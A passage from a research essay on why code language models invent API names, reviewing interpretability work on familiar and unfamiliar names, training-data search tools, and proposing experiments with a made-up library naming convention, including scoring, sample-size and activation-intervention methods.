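Jin and Rinard conclude that the probe itself can't account for a significant part of the result. The size of that part is less clear. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison because it makes the task about equally hard, and the larger network lost only 1.7 points there. The prompts also showed where the robot should end up under the original meanings, which could have helped the original probes.

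They also did not alter the hidden state to check whether the model wrote a different program. As they mention, Li and colleagues did this kind of test on a transformer trained on Othello games. After Li's team changed the board position they had found in its hidden states, the model's next moves fitted the changed board.

Training on text alone can therefore produce internal states that represent more than the text. This is evidence against the claim that a next-token predictor can learn only surface statistics. But it doesn't show that large models represent naming conventions, because the Karel model used only five commands and never had to invent a name.

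### How models put words together

Most of the evidence concerns names that a model reads, though it might also be possible to observe a model composing a name, since an invented name usually takes several tokens. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that when a prompt contains a name of several tokens, early parts of the network combine the name's information at its last token, and later parts retrieve facts about the name from there.

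Writing is different because the last token doesn't exist yet. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, to join the first letters of four words, and traced its features. They found that separate features promoted the individual letters and that none represented the finished word before the model had written it. The model nearly always got the first three letters right but got the end wrong about 10% of the time.

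A model could build `to_vorl` in the same way, with one mechanism favouring `to_` after `df.` and another copying "vorl" from the request. No internal state would then correspond to the whole name or to the pattern behind it. But the earlier result came from a single example of an unusual task, and a model may handle names that follow a familiar pattern differently.

Jin and Rinard found a slight sign of planning in the Karel model. Their best probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for assuming the current state wouldn't change. But the probe did worse than that assumption when predicting one command ahead.

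### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have had more success in finding out whether a model recognises a name. Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. For each feature from a sparse autoencoder, they then calculated

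$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on every known name and no unknown one scores 1. To find a general signal, the team chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They did the same in reverse for unknown names.

The resulting features respond to more than how a name looks. In the smaller model, the "known" feature was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" feature was active for "Turquoise Submarine", a nonexistent title with the same grammar pattern. The "unknown" feature was also active for "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

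The team also tested whether the model uses these features. Increasing the "unknown" feature made the smaller chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing that direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. Increasing the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The team used ten random features as a comparison. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

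Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have a related mechanism. Features that promote a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. When asked about a less famous author, the model declined to answer. It also declined for Karpathy when researchers suppressed the familiar-name features, but the suppression had to be strong, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

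### Does the same signal exist for API names?

The Karpathy error resembles `to_sas`. A code model's strong familiarity with pandas might suppress doubt about a particular method that the model has never seen. This would help explain why models invent functions in well-known libraries, but nobody seems to have published a test of these features on function or package names.

The closest studies look for signs of incorrect code in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a method used to study known and unknown names and applies it to correct and incorrect programs. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) cites several studies that found signs of hallucination in hidden states and argues that these signs can help detect hallucination in code. Code can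 be wrong for many reasons besides an invented name, so neither result identifies a signal for functions that don't exist.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models have a familiarity signal. Most of the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could usually distinguish valid from invalid package names in their own output. In CloudAPIBench, models tended to give lower probabilities to the names in invalid calls. A familiarity signal could produce both results, but so could other differences between common and rare strings.

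Even if code models have the signal, they may have little opportunity to use it. A chat model can decline to answer a question about an unknown player, but a model that has already written `df.` has to write something next, and a refusal is not a normal way to continue a line of code.

The signal would also come too late to explain how a model composes a name. Ferrando and colleagues measured it at the last token of a name already in the prompt, so an invented method could be measured the same way only after the model had written all of `to_sas`. The feature might then distinguish `to_sas` from `to_stata`, which has the same form but exists, and so help the model detect its mistake. But it would respond the same way however the model had produced the name.

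## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

An experiment can separate the explanations only where they predict different results, which they don't for a name like `to_sas`. The table lists four observations on which they differ:

| Observation | Recall | Surface statistics | Analogy | Abstract convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the whole name in the training text? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
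| Which simple model best predicts the choice of name? | A list of remembered names | An n-gram model with a cache | An exemplar model | A rule model |
| What ending does a new function get if the most similar names break the pattern it should follow? | Whatever a remembered name has | The most common ending nearby | The ending of the most similar names | The ending the convention requires |
| What changes when a researcher alters the relevant internal state? | One name | One string, wherever it might occur | Names close to the altered example | All names under the convention |

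Each row can be tested with an experiment. A real model may mix the four mechanisms, in which case its results would fall between the columns. Researchers have tried parts of these experiments on other material, but apparently nobody has run all four on API names.

### Search the training text for each name

To tell whether a model composed a name or recalled it, a researcher needs a model whose training text is public. One candidate is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. In its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI says anyone can download the training data, which includes program code, and copies of the model from each main stage of training.

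The invented names have to come from the model whose training text is searched, because GPT-4 may have read names that are absent from Olmo's training text. Churilov reports that Spracklen and colleagues published their programming tasks, their lists of real packages and the code that extracts and checks names. A researcher could run the same tasks on Olmo 3 and collect the package names it invents.

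The institute's search tool, OLMoTrace, highlights the parts of a response that appear word for word in the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest matching passages but keeps only those made of the rarest tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. A passage also can't start in the middle of a word or continue past a full stop, so the tool would cut `pandas.read_csv` in two. A name without a highlight may therefore still be in the training text.

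It is safer to count names directly by querying infini-gram, the search engine that OLMoTrace runs on. Its documentation, *API Endpoint*, lists the collections it covers, including the training data of several OLMo 2 models and the Pile. The engine matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" counts the word and not the letter. The name `to_sas` may have different tokens after a dot than after a space, so a researcher would have to search for both, as well as for other formats such as `toSAS`.

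The engine can also count how often two parts of a name occur within 100 tokens of each other, or within up to 1,000 if the user raises the limit. If a part is very common, the engine checks only a sample of documents and can return zero for a pair that does occur. The documentation lists "birds" and "oil" as a pair that might produce this error. A zero for common subtokens like "read" and "to" would therefore be very weak evidence that they never occur together.

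If the whole name turns up, the researcher has to read the documents to see whether it exists in another library or appears only by mistake, as in the `to_sas` tutorial. If no form of the name turns up but its parts do, the model composed it from them.

A match doesn't prove recall, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace finds as causes of the response. Even if one of the roughly 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data mentions `to_sas`, the model might have produced the name without it. *Influence functions* address this by estimating how much a particular training document shaped an answer. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used them to study where a model's social reasoning comes from. A similar study of names could estimate whether the one tutorial mattered.

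If a name is absent from the training data, the model can't have recalled it whole, but it may still have copied a longer passage and changed the name in it. Exact search handles such changes poorly, according to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026). The paper instead uses a neural network to find 100 similar snippets, then ranks them by the short character sequences they share with the model's code.

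They tested the search method on code after replacing some repeated words with random strings. It matched an established plagiarism detector on fragments of 30 tokens and outperformed it on fragments of 60 tokens or more. An API name is far too short for this method, but the code around it may be long enough. If the search found a nearly identical passage containing `df.to_stata` where the model had written `df.to_sas`, a good explanation would be that the model remembered the passage and replaced `stata` with `sas`.

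### Fit rival models to the same names

Researchers can test which of several simple models best predicts a set of composed names. Hofmann and colleagues compared rules and analogies this way for English suffixes. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) applies the idea to a transformer trained on sequences from a fixed number of random processes. It compares the transformer's predictions with those of four ideal predictors. Two know the training processes and work out which one produced the current sequence, and the other two use only the current sequence. Within each pair, one predictor uses the frequencies of single items and the other uses the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. The comparison shows which strategy the transformer resembles at each stage of training.

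For API names, the rivals would be an n-gram model with smoothing and a cache, an exemplar model and a rule learner. All of them would learn from the language model's own training text, see the same prompt and choose from the same candidates, such as `to_vorl`, `write_vorl`, `save_vorl` and `vorl_dump`. The score of rival $m$ is the average log-probability it gives to the language model's choices:

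$$L_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_m(y_i \mid c_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the name the language model chose after prompt $c_i$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. Higher scores are better. A rival that always gives the chosen name a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one that always gives it 0.5 scores −0.69.

infini-gram can return n-gram probabilities from the training text, but they need smoothing. Without it, many composed names will have a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single such name would put the n-gram model last. The researcher should also choose the cache's weight, and every other setting, before seeing the names used to compare the models, to avoid repeating the problem with Nguyen's 378 rules.

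The exemplar model should also have two versions, one that compares how names are spelled and one that compares what the functions do. A language model could measure how similar the functions are, but its measurements might already reflect the naming convention, because it would rate functions with similar names as similar. Programmers who see only descriptions of the functions could rate them instead, which would avoid this problem.

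If the rule learner predicted the language model's choices better than both exemplar models did, those choices would be more like the output of a rule than of the analogies the researcher tried, though another analogical model might still do better. If an exemplar model predicted them best, the language model might still contain a convention that other influences often outweigh. If all the competing models predicted badly, they most likely had the wrong information about the functions. Names from real code also give the researcher little control over which competing models make different predictions, whereas a made-up library can be designed so that their predictions differ on every item.

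### A made-up library with an unfamiliar convention

Suppose a private Python library for tables has 40 functions. Twenty change the table they receive, and their names end in `_ip`, for "in place". The other twenty return a changed copy and leave the original alone, and their names have no special ending. This convention conflicts with common usage, since Python's `sort` method changes a list in place without such an ending. A model that followed common usage would leave `_ip` off the names of in-place functions.

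The researcher then asks for functions that aren't among the 40. Each of these *held-out* functions has a name whose closest relatives in the library belong to the other class:

| New function | Most similar names in the library | Name by similarity of spelling | Name by the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the rows of the caller's own table | `flip_cells`, `flip_dates`, `flip_tags` | `flip_rows` | `flip_rows_ip` |
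| Returns a copy with shortened labels | `trim_cells_ip`, `trim_dates_ip`, `trim_tags_ip` | `trim_labels_ip` | `trim_labels` |

The researcher can check in advance that an exemplar model really gives the wrong answer. Suppose the three `flip_` functions are at distance 1 from the new name and the other 37 functions are at distance 4, with $s = 1$ in the formula of the Generalized Context Model. The model then gives `_ip` a probability of

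$$\frac{20e^{-4}}{20e^{-4} + 3e^{-1} + 17e^{-4}} = 0.21$$

so it favours `flip_rows`. For the function that shortens labels, the same calculation gives `_ip` 0.79, which is also wrong. Any item on which spelling and the convention agree should be left out of the main score.

The experiment also has to rule out simple counts. In the table, "cells", "dates" and "tags" each appear once with `_ip` and once without it, so a model can't predict the ending from the word just before it. "Rows" and "labels" should be balanced in the same way or absent from the 40 names. The descriptions also have to vary, because if every in-place function came with the words "changes the table", a program could learn to write `_ip` after "changes". Showing the behaviour in the code of the 40 functions and describing each new function in fresh words would help avoid this.

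The ending gives a hint, because a model may have learned that "ip" can stand for "in place". Half of the libraries should therefore reverse the convention, so that functions returning a copy end in `_ip` and functions working in place don't. A model that relied only on the abbreviation would do well on the normal libraries and badly on the reversed ones.

Building a library from scratch is safer than renaming an existing one. Zan and colleagues reworded the descriptions for Monkey, the disguised version of pandas, by hand so that no model could have seen them. But *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* acknowledges that such disguised libraries may not give a fair test, because they keep the original library's structure.

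### Put the library in the prompt or in the training data

A researcher can put the 40 functions in the prompt, which is quick and works with any model, or in the training data, which requires a model they can train. The choice may affect the answer. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested both in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, using a design called *partial exposure*.

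In a simple version, a model learns that red circles and blue circles have one label and blue squares have another. It then has to label a red square. Shape alone predicts the label in every example, so a model that uses the simplest rule gives the red square the label for squares. A model that compares the red square with the examples chooses each label about half the time, because the red square is as similar to the red circle as to the blue square.

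Small transformers trained from scratch always followed the rule if they had learned the examples in training. If the examples were in the prompt, the models compared the examples instead. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule even when the examples were in the prompt, while one with 1 billion parameters hardly did. Further training on tasks that needed a rule made a small transformer follow rules when the examples were in its prompt too.

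In the `_ip` test, a function's verb corresponds to colour, and whether the function changes its input corresponds to shape. The test is stricter than partial exposure because comparing the spelling of examples leads to the wrong answer instead of an even split between answers. Chan and colleagues' results mean that a model could fail with the library in its prompt and succeed after training on it, so both versions are worth running.

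### Score the whole name

A model's preference between two names is a difference of summed log-probabilities. The sum has to include the opening bracket after the name, because `flip_rows` is also the beginning of `flip_rows_ip`. Without the bracket, the shorter string can never have the lower probability. With $S$ as the sum over all of a string's tokens, the preference for `_ip` is

$$D = S(\texttt{flip\_rows\_ip(}) - S(\texttt{flip\_rows(})$$

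Suppose the model gives `_ip` a probability of 0.30 and the bracket 0.60 after `flip_rows`, and gives the bracket 0.95 after `_ip`. The longer name then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 and the shorter one 0.60, so $D$ is −0.74 and the model would usually write the shorter name.

Dividing each sum by the number of tokens is a common correction for length, but here it can reverse the result. If "flip", "_" and "rows" together contribute −6, the average is −7.26 / 5 = −1.45 for the longer name and −6.51 / 4 = −1.63 for the shorter one. The longer name now has the higher average, although the model is only about half as likely to write it.

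A better control is a scrambled library with the same functions, in which the endings are unrelated to what the functions do. Suppose the model gives the longer name 0.10 and the shorter one 0.80 after reading the scrambled version. $D$ is then −2.08, and the difference between the two conditions is

$$D_{\text{library}} - D_{\text{scrambled}} = -0.74 - (-2.08) = 1.34$$

The regular library has almost quadrupled the odds of `_ip` against the plain name, but the model would still usually write the plain name. Both results matter because the raw difference shows what the model would write and the corrected one shows the library's effect.

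Because both conditions use the same two strings, any fixed preference for short names or common tokens largely cancels out. The researcher should still check that the tokenizer splits "flip_rows" the same way in both names. An item counts as correct if the corrected difference favours the name that the convention requires.

Half of the new functions need `_ip` and half don't, so a model that always prefers one ending scores 50%. A model that goes by spelling scores well below 50%. The researcher should report the two halves separately, because 50% could mean that the model guessed or that it got every plain name right and every `_ip` name wrong.

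### How many functions the test needs

A score of 65% would be a modest but real tendency to follow the convention. To tell it from 50%, the researcher needs enough items that chance would rarely produce such a score. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 65%. The first requirement contributes 1.96 to the formula and the second 0.84:

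$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35}}{0.65 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 85$$

This formula uses a normal approximation, and an exact test needs about 90 items. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more, for example 194 items if the true rate were 60%.

The 85 items have to be independent, but functions from one library aren't. A model that has noticed the convention will probably apply it to several functions, and one that has misread the library will get several wrong. If each library supplies $m$ items and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the required number becomes

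$$n_{\text{clustered}} = 85 \times \bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With ten items per library and a correlation of 0.2, the researcher needs 238 items from 24 libraries. With five items per library, 153 items from 31 libraries are enough. If the correlation were 1, each library would count as a single item, so the test would need 85 libraries.

Treating related answers as independent can badly overstate the evidence. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, cites a result by Miller that standard errors can more than triple once they account for related answers. If the standard error tripled, the test would need nine times as many items, 765 instead of 85. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. To estimate uncertainty,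 it resamples whole questions along with all their paraphrases. In the `_ip` test, the researcher would resample whole libraries.

### Two experiments with controlled training

Nobody appears to have trained a model on a library like this one, but two studies have tested generalisation by inserting made-up words into training data. Both show how this kind of experiment can go wrong.

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small transformers, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on an artificial language. In a sentence like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", "mundi", "zeppo" and "frell" stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. Each kind of object, such as a blicket, always had the same shape but varied in colour and texture. A child who learns many such words comes to expect that a new noun will also go with a particular shape. Psychologists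 call such an expectation about a whole class of categories an *overhypothesis*.

Cacioli ran 120 training runs and tested the models on 1,040 forced-choice items. The models always preferred the right shape for nouns from training. For new nouns, they chose the right shape 50% to 52% of the time overall in the main condition, about as often as guessing would. He concludes that the models had memorised examples without learning that shape is what members of a category share.

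The main test doesn't fully support the conclusion. In each of the 200 items with new nouns, the model had to choose between two shapes without having been shown an object with that name. Knowing that all zulls share a shape doesn't reveal which shape, so even a model with the overhypothesis would have had to guess.

Cacioli also gave the models one example of a new noun before the question. This improved the average rank of the right shape from 5.65 to 4.28, but the rank was nearly the same, 4.33, when the question after the example was about a different new noun. The example therefore made its shape word more likely in general, without linking it to the noun.

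Even this result has another possible explanation. Training had never adjusted the numbers that represent the new nouns, and the models' hidden states for them were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. A model that can't distinguish two nouns can't link the shape to only one of them. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the representations of trained ones, the similarity fell to 0.735, about the same as for trained nouns.

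A separate test gives better evidence that the models relied on sentence patterns. In one version of the language, some nouns went with a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape. The models chose the right texture 98% to 100% of the time when they saw the noun in its usual sentence pattern, but only 14% to 24% of the time when they saw the noun alone. Cacioli acknowledges that his very regular sentences may have encouraged this shortcut.

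An experiment with the `_ip` library should use new names built from familiar subtokens such as "flip" and "rows", show the model enough examples for the convention to determine the answer, and vary the code around the names.

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) used more natural text. For each test item, they inserted between 0 and 100 sentences with made-up words into 16 million words of Wikipedia, then trained a small model on the result. They tested whether the model chose correct sentences over incorrect ones for seven grammatical patterns.

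In one test, the model had to prefer "has devoted herself" to "has devoted himself" after a made-up name. The training sentences gave three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence in training | Example after the made-up name | Result over the seven patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence as in the test | "has devoted herself" | Usually improved with more examples |
| The same structure with other words | "is painting herself" | Helped in about half of the patterns |
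| A different structure | "judges her work" | Rarely helped |

For one pattern, more examples with a different structure made the model worse. The test required it to recognise that a made-up verb needs an object. In the training sentences, the verb came last because its object appeared earlier, and the model seems to have learned the wrong word-order rule, that nothing should follow the verb.

The choice of made-up words mattered as much as the evidence. The team mostly used artificial tags that gave no clue to their grammar. With word-like inventions ending in a plural -s, the model chose correctly in 81% to 91% of cases in three tests without having seen any of the words in training, because the familiar ending revealed the answer. With the tags, it scored 47% to 62%.

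Oba and colleagues trained a very small model, so their results can't show what a current model would learn from the same evidence. But they suggest that a failure after five `_ip` functions would mean little. A researcher should vary the number of examples and include some new functions whose code looks quite different from anything in training.

### What the `_ip` result would leave open

A score well above 50% would rule out analogy based on spelling as the main explanation, but not analogy based on meaning. A model might compare the new function with others that change their input, copy `_ip` from them, and name `flip_rows_ip` correctly without a separate state for the convention.

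The items make it harder, but not impossible, for a model to choose the right ending by analogy. `flip_rows_ip` shares its basic operation with the `flip_` functions, so a comparison of everything the functions do would still favour the plain ending. To get `_ip`, the model has to give most weight to whether a function changes its input, which makes the analogy very close to a rule.

The researcher could also vary how similar the in-place examples are to the new function, to see whether any difference remains. Suppose adding functions that sort or shuffle a table's rows in place makes `flip_rows_ip` much more likely, but adding equally many in-place functions for dates doesn't. The model is then probably drawing analogies to particular examples, since a convention should apply about equally in both cases. But a model that uses the convention might also be less likely to apply it to unfamiliar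 operations, so this result would favour analogy without proving it.

A model may score low because it didn't notice the convention, didn't understand what the new function does, or has a strong habit of writing plain names. Stating the convention in the prompt would test the first explanation, since a model that then succeeds could apply the rule but hadn't inferred it. Asking the model whether each function changes its input would test whether it understood the functions. Programmers should take the same test. If they can't name the functions correctly after reading the library, the test items are flawed.

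Even a perfect score would show only that the model can pick up a new convention. It might still write `to_parquet` from memory when it uses pandas.

### Alter the state behind the names

The made-up library also makes it easier to look for an abstract convention inside the model, because the researcher can create two versions that differ only in the convention. Functions that change their input could end in `_ip` in one version and `_mut`, for "mutate", in the other.

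The researcher runs a model on both versions and records its hidden states after it has read the 40 functions. The researcher then performs an *interchange intervention*, rerunning the model on the `_ip` version and replacing its hidden states at that point with those from the `_mut` version. The model then names ten new functions, five that change their input and five that return a copy.

If the state encodes the convention, all five in-place functions should now end in `_mut`, and the other five should still have no suffix. If `_mut` also appears on functions that return a copy, the change has only made that string more likely. If `_mut` appears only on functions that resemble one particular example, the state is probably specific to that example.

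Interchange has an advantage over adding a steering direction to the hidden state. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains, steering can push a model into states that no ordinary input produces. It might change the output by altering a part of the state that is the same for every input and so carries no information in normal use. An interchanged state comes from a real run of the model, so swapping such a constant part would have no effect.

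If the researcher uses steering, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) suggests two comparisons. One inserts the model's own activation from a matched prompt, and the other rescales the steering direction to the size of the natural difference between prompts. A direction that produces `_mut` only at ten times that size would be poor evidence of how the model normally chooses names.

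A separate experiment should test the effect of the names' format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) keeps the steering the same but changes how the possible answers are presented, because steering that seems to control an answer's meaning may control its position or form. The researcher could similarly rewrite all the made-up library's names in camelCase. A state that encodes the convention should then produce `flipRowsMut`, while one that only promotes the characters "_mut" should fail or put an underscore where it doesn't belong.

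The 40 original functions are still in the prompt, and the model can look back at them when it writes each new name, so the old `_ip` endings might override the change. The researcher could alter the state again at each new name, or stop the model from looking back at the examples after the point of the interchange. Blocking access to the examples also tests analogy. A model that compares each new function with individual examples should do worse without access to them, while a convention stored separately could survive. But the stored state might contain traces of several examples, so survival wouldn't rule out analogy based on meaning.

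If the names change together, the researcher has found a state that controls the convention in this library. That state may not affect how the model names functions in pandas, which would need its own intervention. If the names don't change, the convention may be spread over many tokens and layers, or the model may keep several copies of it, in which case replacing only one would have no effect.
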